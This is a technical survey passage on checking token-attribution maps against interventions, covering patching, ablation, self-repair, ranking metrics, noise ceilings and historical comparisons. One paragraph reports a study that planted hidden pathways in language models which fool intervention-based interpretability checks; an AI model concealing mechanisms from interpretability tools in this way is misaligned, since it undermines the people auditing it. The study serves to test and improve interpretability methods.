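| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 0 |

The two copies of the record behave like the first circuit, so their effect shows up under restoring but not under noising. The label "river" and the letter beside it behave like the second, so an experimenter who only restores would conclude that neither matters.

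Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different quantities in general. In the notation used here, they differ by an interaction term:

$$E_{\text{noise}}=E_{\text{restore}}+I,\qquad I=D(x)-D(x'\mid h'\leftarrow h)-D(x\mid h\leftarrow h')+D(x')$$

The interaction $I$ measures how much the effect of the patched part depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is −1 in the first row of the table and +1 in the second. If two prompts differ in a single token and the experimenter swaps that token's initial vector, $I$ is zero, because the swap turns one prompt completely into the other. $I$ can be large when the experimenter patches a later layer or the prompts differ in several places.

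Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by both measures. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. Another task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correlation on this task was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15. The study ranked heads, not tokens, but a researcher who patches token positions in later layers faces the same choice. Keeping the two prompts similar reduces the problem, because the interaction shrinks as the patched vector and the model's other activations differ less between the runs.

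Testing parts together can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve source tokens form 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets. The results can also be hard to interpret. On the Mary and John task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7, presumably because some of the other heads normally reduce the logit difference.

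The same problem arises in image models. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and treats each as a token. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, point out that deleting one square of a cat may change the output little if other squares also show the cat. Adding one square to a blank picture doesn't work well either, because the square loses its context. They therefore run the model on the full picture, save the vectors for one square and its neighbors in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and insert these into a run on a blank picture. These vectors already contain some context from the full picture, so the square can score highly even if other squares would have had the same effect. But its score may also include credit for information that came from elsewhere in the picture.

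A reference effect of zero is correct if the question is whether the model would have given the same answer without the first copy of "river: M", but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the model made no use of that copy.

### Self-repair

The measured effect of removing a component is also often smaller than the contribution it had made, because later components change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In the Mary and John task, for example, "backup" heads take over when an experimenter removes the heads that normally copy the name.

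Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposition is there before the ablation, and is not a reaction to the damage as the usual description suggests. Suppose one component adds 10 to the lead of "M", and a later neuron subtracts 30% of whatever it receives from that component. The lead is 7. If we ablate the component, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the lead falls by 7 instead of 10. It looks as though the neuron has repaired part of the damage, but it follows the same 30% rule before and after the ablation.

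To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters factual statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons step by step from their value on a statement to their value on its true or false counterpart, and measured the contribution of 81 later units. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 in the opposite direction to the core neurons and 16 in the same direction. A unit that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat and then risen. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings of the core neurons predicted those at two intermediate settings fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

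The evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights favored or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". The mix of opposing and supporting units may be quite different elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same pattern, all of them opposing. Standing opposition is therefore a good explanation for part of self-repair, but I would not yet extend it to every case.

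Their analysis also shows why "removal" is a poor description of zeroing. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin. The neutral value, which carries no information about the verdict, is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement moves it past the false twin's value, so it signals "false" more strongly than the twin does. Setting it to 0 on the false twin strengthens the correct verdict. The neuron's average over many prompts is usually closer to neutral than 0 is, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it can still be far off for individual pairs.

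### Unnatural inputs and states

An ablation may also change the answer for reasons that have little to do with the token. A model that has seen thousands of well-formed records may answer differently when given "river:, stone: K." because it is malformed. The first token of a prompt is especially awkward to ablate because so many heads attend to it by default. Blanking it could disturb all of those heads, even if the word itself was irrelevant.

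If a model never saw zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks in training, replacing a token with one of them measures how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input, not the role the original token played. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection.

Patching avoids strange vectors, since each one comes from a real run, but it can still create strange combinations. Suppose we insert the vector for "T" at position 3 after layer 10. The vectors at the comma and the word "stone" may already contain information about "M" from earlier layers. The model would then represent two different letters for one record, which no ordinary prompt would cause.

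A patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could respond when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which of about 1.4 million interventions had succeeded because of them.

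Trained interventions were especially prone to this. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in the residual stream that changes the answer when swapped between two runs. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more easily detected kinds of hidden pathway, those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task. The search finds such shortcuts because its training favors any direction that produces the right output.

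The results were more reassuring for unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task under one restricted version of the search. The check can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range, so the true shares could be higher. Still, these results give no reason to think that ordinary patching works mostly through accidental routes.

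Measuring how far the inserted vector lies from normal ones can fail to identify bad patches. In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance to the nearest normal vector did worse than chance at picking out false successes on the pronoun task, for every model. The false successes tended to be closer to normal vectors than the real ones were. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags unusual vectors and treats them as suspect if the patch has an effect of at least 10% of the original difference. But a patch at the right place would also have a large effect.

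### The choice of second prompt

A patch can only detect a difference between its two prompts, as the Colosseum example showed. For the river prompt, "river: T" tests the letter and "cloud: M" tests the label, while "river: 7" also changes the answer from a letter to a digit. Each experiment compares the same map against a different reference, and none measures the importance of position 3 in general.

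A second prompt may not remove what researchers assume it removes. In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work used prompts with a starting year ending in 01 for contrast, assuming that these did not require the model to compare numbers. Ferrando and Voita object that the model still has to avoid "00". In their information flow routes, the heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for the 01 prompts, and became less important only when the starting year ended in 00.

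They conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective. But their comparison uses their own attribution method, so it shows that the two contrasts differ without measuring how much the patching results would change. A result that depends on the contrast is subjective only if the researcher doesn't state the contrast, since "this head matters for telling 32 from 00" is a definite claim.

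### An audit of head ablation

An ablation can also mislead because its code does not do what the experimenter intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this problem in an existing program for GPT-2 small. The program was supposed to switch off one attention head at a time, but it intervened one step too late.

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The matrix mixes the heads, so the first 64 numbers after it do not come from the first head alone. Suppose a layer had two heads with outputs 3 and 5, and the matrix turned these into their sum and difference, (8, −2). Removing the first head by setting its output to zero before the matrix would give (5, −5). Setting the first number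 after the matrix to zero would instead give (0, −2), which removes part of both heads' contributions.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty version were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones ($r$ = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. The mistake is easy to make because the natural way to write the code is to hook into the output of the whole attention block. Anyone who had used the faulty version as a reference would have rejected an accurate map of the heads.

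Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, because accuracy could hide damage from an intervention. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the comparison arithmetic questions. Accuracy on arithmetic could not fall any further, and on copying, an intervention could lower the model's confidence in the correct answer without changing its top answer.

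With the ablation corrected, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the five chosen heads. This is strong evidence that these heads affect the output more than most.

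The data for GPT-2 small support the claim that the five heads affect copying, but not that they are specific to copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and removing the five also hurt arithmetic. The extra damage to copying was 0.139, suggestive but not clearly more than removing random heads would cause ($p$ = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples, having committed to it in advance, and the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p$ = 0.274). The five heads selected in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass this test.

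All of Huang's ablations set heads to zero, so some of the damage may come from putting the model in an unnatural state. The controls are useful for token maps too. If replacing a token that the map marks as important does no more harm than replacing a random token of the same kind, there is no token-specific effect to explain.

### The case against patching

Ferrando and Voita cite some of these problems as reasons to avoid interventions altogether. Patching requires people to design pairs of prompts, which limits it to text that fits a template. It also needs a new run for every component or link, and later components may compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. Their method, information flow routes, needs only one run and works on any text. Self-repair cannot affect it because it involves no intervention.

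Patching's reliance on templates is a limitation, because a researcher who wants to explore how a model processes ordinary web pages can't write a matching counterfactual for every sentence. The amount of computation matters less when checking a map than when searching the whole model, since an experimenter can test a sample of tokens or links. Izadi and colleagues also found a way to compute the patches for all the squares of a picture in one additional pass.

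Approximations that save compute are riskier. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches on a small model that completes Python documentation, the correlation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice too large. The method was still good at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified, so it may be useful for deciding what to test, but it shouldn't serve as the reference.

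The argument about self-repair fails for a simpler reason. Self-repair does not affect a method that never intervenes, because such a method never measures the effects of a change. If a neuron would compensate for the loss of a head, that compensation is part of what would happen without the head, and a map drawn from the original run cannot show it. Kadem and Zheng accept that redundancy and interactions can make ablation results ambiguous, but they still insist on causal evidence for causal claims.

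Ferrando and Voita test whether their routes find the right heads by comparing them with circuits that earlier researchers had found by patching. The routes contained most of the heads in those circuits, along with general-purpose heads that were active on almost every prompt. When they subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt, the general-purpose heads disappeared. This suggests that the two approaches complement each other, but the agreement would mean very little if patching could not be trusted.

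### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that still relies on interventions but takes the objections to them seriously. An attribution is faithful, for a given model and a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict the measured effects to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model's training prepared it for the altered states the interventions create.

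Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the second condition. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each text with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here", and replacing "M" with it creates a kind of input the model has seen many times. A token's score is the drop in the answer's logit when the mask replaces that token. Their definition unsurprisingly suits their company's model, but the requirement is still sensible.

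Most decoder-only models have had no such training, which counts against using masking and blank-out as references for them. Replacing "M" with "T" looks much safer, since "river: T" is as ordinary a prompt as the original. A suitable replacement can be harder to find in normal prose, where changing one word may make the sentence ungrammatical or false.

Madsen and colleagues require values edited inside the model to stay within the range seen in normal runs. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this requirement is too lenient. In one version of their test, every neuron affected by a hidden pathway stayed within its normal range, and only the combination of values was unusual. Their detector was much less reliable in this version, and on one task in Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than chance.

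Validity doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. Suppose Steerling-8B receives the prompt with two copies of "river: M", and masking either copy alone leaves the answer's logit unchanged. Both copies then score zero. Those scores correctly predict the effect of masking one token, but they also predict that masking both would do nothing, when it would remove the answer. Under the definition, this failure shows up only if the stated set of interventions includes masking both copies together.

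## How agreement between a map and an intervention is scored

After measuring a reference effect for each source token, an experimenter compares those effects with the map's scores. The two are in different units, since a rollout score is a share of a vector and a reference effect is a change in a logit difference or log-probability. Most researchers therefore compare how the two rank the sources, or remove the top-ranked sources and measure what happens.

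Comparing a map with other maps is not a substitute for testing it against an intervention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that existing attribution methods did not correlate with one another on a transformer, so a new map's disagreement with them is weak evidence against it. Agreement is also weak evidence, because two maps built from the same attention weights can share a mistake.

### Two maps with the same correlation

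Suppose a prompt has five sources, numbered 1 to 5, and removing them one at a time lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Map A ranks the sources 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 from most to least influential, and Map B ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5.

For $n$ sources without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_s$ is the difference between a source's rank in the map and its rank by reference effect. Each map has two sources that are two places off, so the sum is 8 and $\rho$ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6 for both. A within-prompt correlation uses only the sources of one prompt, and researchers then average it over prompts.

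But removing the top source costs 2.0 under Map A and only 0.3 under Map B. The correlation treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom, although most people who look at a map care mainly about the top. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure this directly with the top-$k$ drop, the fall in the log-probability of the response when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed together:

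$$\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k)$$

They set $k$ to 5 and score each sentence of a response separately. If the effects in the example are additive, Map A also scores higher at $k=2$, by 2.9 to 1.2. But at $k=3$, Map B scores higher, by 3.2 to 3.0, because it has the right top three sources, though in the wrong order, while Map A's top three include source 5.

Overlap measures have the same problem. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes several for comparing two attribution methods, and they work equally well for comparing a map with measured effects. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ sources that appear in both lists. At $k=3$, it is two thirds for Map A and 1 for Map B. Rank agreement also requires each source to be at the same rank in both lists. At the same $k$, it is two thirds for Map A and one third for Map B.

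The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a map predicts the effect of removing any group of sources. As in AT2's training, the experimenter removes many random subsets and predicts each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. Calculating it requires numerical scores, so this example assigns 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each map's sources in order of rank. Over all 32 subsets, the LDS is 0.91 for Map A and 0.74 for Map B.

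A map with the correct order and the same evenly spaced scores would get 0.94, not 1, because it predicts that losing sources 2 and 3 together (4 + 3) is worse than losing source 1 (5), when the true effects are 1.2 and 2.0 respectively. A map that gives every source the same score would get 0.75, the same as Map B, because removing more sources usually does more harm. This score is lower when there are many sources and only a few matter, but an LDS is hard to interpret without knowing what a uniform map would get.

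*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds a misattribution rate, the share of a map's top 10 tokens whose measured effect is below 0.01. It shows how often the highlighted tokens hardly matter. The result depends on both the number of tokens counted and the effect threshold. In the example, Map A has no sources with effects below 0.5 among its top two, while Map B has one. If we instead count effects below 0.25 among the top three, Map A has one and Map B has none.

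A deletion curve avoids choosing a single $k$. The experimenter removes the sources one at a time in the map's order and records the total drop after each removal. Map A's curve is 2.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, which averages 2.92. Map B's is 0.3, 1.2, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, which averages 2.32. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) divides this average by the model's original output and calls the result comprehensiveness. For long texts, researchers often remove tokens in blocks. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averages the results, partly because scores can't be compared across datasets if each dataset has its own cut-off.

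Many papers also remove the least important tokens first and report the gap between the two curves. When effects simply add up, the first curve determines the second, so the second is useful only when sources overlap or depend on each other. The direction of the scale also needs checking. *HETA* defines one of its measures as the area under the probability curve when the most important tokens are removed first, and treats higher values as better, even though a good map should make the probability fall early and leave a small area.

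| Score | What it measures | Map A | Map B | Uninformative map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Whether all the sources are in the right order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top-1 drop | Whether the map finds the most important source | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Top-3 drop | Whether it finds the three most important | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| LDS | Whether its scores predict the loss of any group | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
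| Misattribution rate (top 2, below 0.5) | How many highlighted sources hardly matter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of the deletion curve | How fast the answer collapses in the map's order | 2.92 | 2.32 | 2.10 |

The last column is the average over random orderings, except for the LDS, where it is a map with equal scores.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that when two criteria rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation scores better. The criterion should therefore depend on how people will use the map. Someone checking a citation needs the top-$k$ drop, and someone deciding which half of a long context to cut needs the LDS or a deletion curve. The rank correlation is a reasonable summary when no particular use is planned, but it should not be the only score.

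### The noise ceiling

Replacing "M" with "T" in the river prompt might lower the answer's lead by 4, while replacing it with "Q" might lower it by 3. Reference effects are therefore noisy, and even a perfect map would not match them exactly. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the effects of each token's two replacements had an average within-prompt correlation $r$ between 0.59 and 0.71, depending on the dataset.

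Suppose each measured effect is a true effect plus independent noise, with variances $V_T$ and $V_N$. Two repeats then correlate at $r=V_T/(V_T+V_N)$. Averaging them halves the noise variance, so the true effects account for a larger share of the variance in the mean:

$$\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_N/2}=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A map that reproduced the true effects exactly would correlate with the mean at the square root of this share:

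$$\rho_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With $m$ repeats, the ceiling is $\sqrt{mr/(1+(m-1)r)}$. For two repeats, this is $\sqrt{1.18/1.59}$, or about 0.86, at $r=0.59$ and $\sqrt{1.42/1.71}$, or about 0.91, at $r=0.71$. Ten repeats at $r=0.59$ would raise the ceiling to 0.97.

Jin and colleagues also test how well a map predicts a single replacement and divide the resulting correlation by $r$, the agreement between two replacements. This ratio can mislead because a perfect map would score above 1, since the second replacement is itself noisy. The highest correlation a map can reach with one replacement is $\sqrt r$. In their dataset with $r=0.63$, RIFT's correlation of 0.61 is about 96% of $r$ but only 77% of the 0.79 ceiling.

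The formula assumes that the noise is equally large in both repeats, independent between them, and unrelated to the map's scores. It applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and Jin and colleagues call it only a heuristic for their rank correlations. They also average the absolute sizes of the two changes, so noise in either direction makes an effect look larger.

An intervention can have a high ceiling and still be invalid. If every replacement broke the format of the prompt in the same way, the repeats would agree well and the shared error would count as part of the true effect. Zeroing a vector gives the same result every time, so $r$ and the ceiling are both 1, but zeroing may still be a poor reference.

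### Controls

A correlation of 0.6 means little until we know what much simpler orderings would achieve on the same prompts.

A random ordering has an expected Spearman correlation of zero. But with 12 sources, its standard deviation on any one prompt is 0.30, so correlations of 0.3 will often occur by chance. Averaging over 64 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04. For the top-$k$ drop and the deletion curve, a random ordering's expected score is not zero and has to be measured. In the example, removing a random source causes an average drop of 0.7, so Map B's choice of top source is worse than chance despite its correlation of 0.6. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests scores for features inside a model rather than for tokens, repeats its random draws with 10 seeds so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single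 draw.

The second control ranks tokens by how close they are to the answer. If the relevant text usually comes just before the question, a map that encodes only position will look faithful. In Jin and colleagues' two-hop prompts, where a key leads to a word and that word leads to the letter, the relevant records came after a block of filler, right before the question. Token distance alone reached a correlation of 0.50 on these prompts, but its correlation was close to zero or negative on their other tasks. The distance control exposes this problem, and varying the position of the relevant text in the prompt reduces it.

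The most demanding control is an oracle that marks only which passage is relevant. Suppose sources 1 and 2 in the example form the relevant record. An oracle that gives each of them a 1 and the other three sources a 0 has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the effects, well above both maps. A similar oracle reached 0.65–0.70 on Jin and colleagues' synthetic prompts. A map could therefore score 0.6 on such prompts just by identifying the right record, without distinguishing which words in it matter.

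Finding the relevant record is still useful, because the map is computed without information about which record that is. To test whether a map does more, an experimenter can recompute the correlation using only the tokens outside that record. The effects of those tokens are small and noisy. In the same experiments, the effects measured with two replacements of those tokens correlated at only 0.29–0.43, which puts the ceiling on the map's correlation at about 0.67–0.78.

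### Which tokens, which sign and which average

The choice of tokens to score can change the result more than the choice of map. A map that puts the two most important tokens first and second and orders the rest at random has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.80 with 5 tokens, 0.42 with 12, and 0.06 with 100. The correlation falls even though the map ranks the top two tokens correctly each time.

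*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes this effect in a check on ten responses. The correlation between attribution scores and ablation effects was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had low scores and noise determined their order. Jin and colleagues avoid this by choosing their 12 tokens to include the words of the relevant records, some words of other records, and filler. They acknowledge that this over-represents the relevant words. Their correlations therefore measure how well a map ranks the tokens in that mixture, and would probably be lower over whole prompts.

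The score also depends on whether the effects keep their signs. Suppose removing source 2 raises the log-probability of the answer by 0.9 instead of lowering it, because the source supports a competing answer. A map that ranks the sources 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a correlation of 1 with the absolute effects but only 0.4 with the signed effects, which put source 2 last. Raw attention, rollout and RIFT cannot produce negative scores, so absolute effects are the fairer test of whether they find influential tokens. But a reader who treats a highlighted token as evidence for the answer needs the signed test. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, RIFT's correlations were 0.52–0.68 with absolute effects and 0.29–0.47 with signed ones.

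Pooling tokens from several prompts can even reverse the result. Consider two prompts with three sources each:

| Prompt | Reference effects | Map scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Second | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 |

Within each prompt, the map has the order exactly backwards and the correlation is −1. Pooling all six sources gives +0.54, because both the effects and the scores are larger in the second prompt. This can easily happen with real attention weights, which are larger in short prompts because the total is split among fewer tokens. A person looking at one prompt wants to know which of its tokens matter, so the correlation should be computed within each prompt and then averaged. If we instead average the effects at each position over many prompts and then compute a correlation, we test whether the map has the right typical profile by position.

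The score also depends on the type of correlation. A Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores and effects, not just their ranks as a Spearman correlation does, so a single extreme value can dominate it. On one pair of responses, *reward-lens* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.42 between the attribution scores and patching effects of 64 components, but a Spearman correlation of 0.125. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares patching with its gradient approximation in models that control robots. In one comparison, the Spearman correlation rose about 2.5-fold while the Pearson correlation barely changed, so the approximation got better at ordering the layers but not at estimating the size of their effects.

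### Circular tests

HETA and AT2 have an advantage when a test masks tokens. In the extreme case, if Map A were simply a list of the measured effects of masking each source, it would predict those effects perfectly but add no information to the measurements.

HETA comes close to this, because one of its terms measures how masking a token shifts the model's predictions. *HETA* then compares the map with rollout, gradients and other methods by deleting tokens, which is a very similar intervention. The paper also tests the map by activation patching, which is more independent. But that test doesn't include the masking term on its own, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the formula adds.

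AT2 is a milder case because Cohen-Wang and colleagues test it on examples they did not use for fitting. The map has to generalize, so the test is not strictly circular. But the fitting maximizes a correlation very like the LDS, and the competing attention and gradient maps had no such training. This advantage is legitimate if users want to know what would happen when tokens are masked, but the test should use replacement if they want to know what would happen when "M" became "T".

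A comparison can also be circular because the map and the intervention compute the same quantity. Integrated gradients moves a value in steps from a baseline to its actual level and adds up the gradients along the way. By design, the total equals the change in output between the two ends. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) notes that if the baseline is the average value, this change is exactly the effect of replacing the value with its average. Only rounding and the finite number of steps can bring the correlation between the total and that effect below 1, so a near-perfect correlation is not evidence about the mechanism.

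*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats the metric itself as something to optimize. If a map scores well when removing its top-ranked tokens makes the answer collapse, we can search directly for the ordering that makes it collapse fastest. The resulting map would score best, but finding it takes many runs of the model. Comparisons should therefore report how many interventions each map uses and include a simple baseline that uses the same number.

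### Deciding before measuring

A researcher who tries many maps, metrics and token selections can find a combination that scores well by chance. If they test 20 unrelated, useless maps on ten prompts with 12 sources each, the best one will have an average correlation of about 0.18. Reporting only that map would make it look weakly faithful.

Jin and colleagues originally expected a map based on effective resistance to predict token influence, but found during exploration that the best single route did much better. The exploration prompts could no longer provide a fair test of that finding, so they generated new prompts and fixed the code, sample sizes and decision rule before measuring any effects on the new prompts. Under the rule, RIFT had to beat token distance, rollout and attention flow in every dataset, with a 95% interval for the difference that lay entirely above zero.

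Jin and colleagues also hashed the files, computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents. A hash can show outsiders that nothing changed only if somebody else can verify when the researchers made it. After seeing the results, they added several other maps, including the widest path, and labeled those comparisons as diagnostics. These comparisons deserve less weight than the ones fixed in advance.

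### A protocol in order

1. State the claim that the map is supposed to support, such as "the answer depends on this letter". Choose the intervention and the main score to fit it.
2. Build or collect prompts in which the relevant text appears at different positions. Set most of them aside for the final test.
3. Write a rule for choosing the tokens to score, including tokens that should not matter. Apply the intervention at the same places the map describes. The SHAP study scored features at the last token but intervened at every token, and had to add a last-token condition to make the two comparable.
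4. Use the exploration prompts to try out maps and settings. Measure how well repeated interventions agree, and use the ceiling formula to decide how many repeats the final test needs.
5. Fix the code, the maps, the controls, the sign convention, the number of prompts and the result that would count as success. Publish the plan or a dated hash of it.
6. Compute all the map scores from the unmodified runs, and then measure the reference effects once, with at least two different replacements per token.
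7. Calculate the score within each prompt and average over prompts. Compare two maps by their difference on the same prompts, and compute the interval by resampling whole prompts, since tokens from one prompt are not independent. Report the noise ceiling and all the controls next to the result.
8. Repeat the comparison without the tokens of the relevant passage, and with a second type of intervention that no map used in its own calculation.
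9. Examine the prompts with the largest disagreements one at a time, and label every analysis that was not in the plan.

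## What rank comparisons have found

Researchers have compared attention with the effects of removing words since 2019, and their results range from almost no agreement to correlations above 0.7. The results vary partly because the experiments used different models, interventions and choices of tokens, and partly because the maps combine attention weights in different ways. Attention weights hold a good deal of information about influence, but the most common ways of combining them lose much of it.

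### The first tests, 2019 to 2020

The best-known early test is *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace. They compared the attention weight on each word in text classifiers with two other measures of the word's importance. These were leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when they removed the word, and the gradient of the output with respect to the word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. They conceded that neither measure is enough to explain a model, but chose them because each has a clear meaning.

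Wiegreffe and Pinter summarize the result in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Attention did not correlate strongly with either the gradient or the effect of removing a word, although these two measures correlated well with each other. Removing a word lets attention shift to other words, while this gradient ignores such shifts. Their agreement suggests that the shifts had little effect on which words mattered in these classifiers, and that attention's weak correlation with both measures had some other cause.

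Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace treated attention weights as if they were independent of the parameters that compute them. The objection applies most strongly to a second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, because such a search can find weights that the model would never produce. It applies less to the leave-one-out comparison, which reruns the model on a real text with one token removed.

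In the same year, Serrano and Smith set individual attention weights to zero and measured the effect on the output. Zeroing a weight suits a raw attention map better than removing the word does, because a raw weight describes a single link. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the attention weights predicted the effects of zeroing them, but gradients predicted them better.

Abnar and Zuidema took the question to transformers in 2020. They trained a small encoder, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". It was right 96% of the time. The model reads its prediction from a special summary token, so this token is the target position. For 2,000 sentences, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token, a form of blank-out that uses a token instead of zeros, and measured the change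 in the probability of the correct class. These are the average Spearman correlations between the maps at each layer and those changes:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow do far better than raw attention, which is the main evidence for both methods. But in this model, raw attention in the first layer does about as well as either method at full depth, without needing either formula. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's argument, because each position in the first layer still holds only its own token.

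The first row also shows how much a single token can affect the correlation. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by giving the summary token an extra half of the weight, which leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. Yet the correlation falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. In a sentence of 15 tokens, moving one token from last place to first lowers a perfect correlation to 0.625, so the summary token's new rank could account for most of the fall.

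The correlations were much lower in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 100 sentences whose sentiment it had to judge. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the small model, they had been 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The small model may be an easy case, because it was trained from scratch on one grammar task in which a single noun usually decides the answer.

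### What averaging loses

Many people turn a language model's attention into a map by averaging it over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this method on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. The models summarized news articles or answered questions from documents, using four datasets with 400 examples each. Some tests used single tokens as sources, and others used whole sentences. The researchers scored the maps by top-5 drop and LDS.

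Averaged attention did quite poorly for Phi. On the question about the shortest field goal, it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Earlier work by the same group also found that averaged attention came close to ablation-based methods for some models and was very inaccurate for others. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will be accurate on another.

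AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head, consistently beat averaged attention and a map based on the size of the gradient. Its training starts with the same coefficient for every head, which gives the averaged map, so its improvement over averaged attention comes entirely from learning how much to weight each head. Phi's attention weights must therefore have held information that averaging lost. Phi's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while Llama's were spread more evenly, so a fixed rule such as "use the middle layers" would not have suited both models.

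AT2 also performed about as well as a method that needs much more computation, running at least 32 ablations on every new example and fitting a separate linear model to the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this method "an oracle of sorts" for AT2. But matching it does not show that AT2 predicts the effects as well as possible, because a document can easily have more tokens than the method has ablations. In that case, the method can estimate a score for each token only by assuming that most scores are zero.

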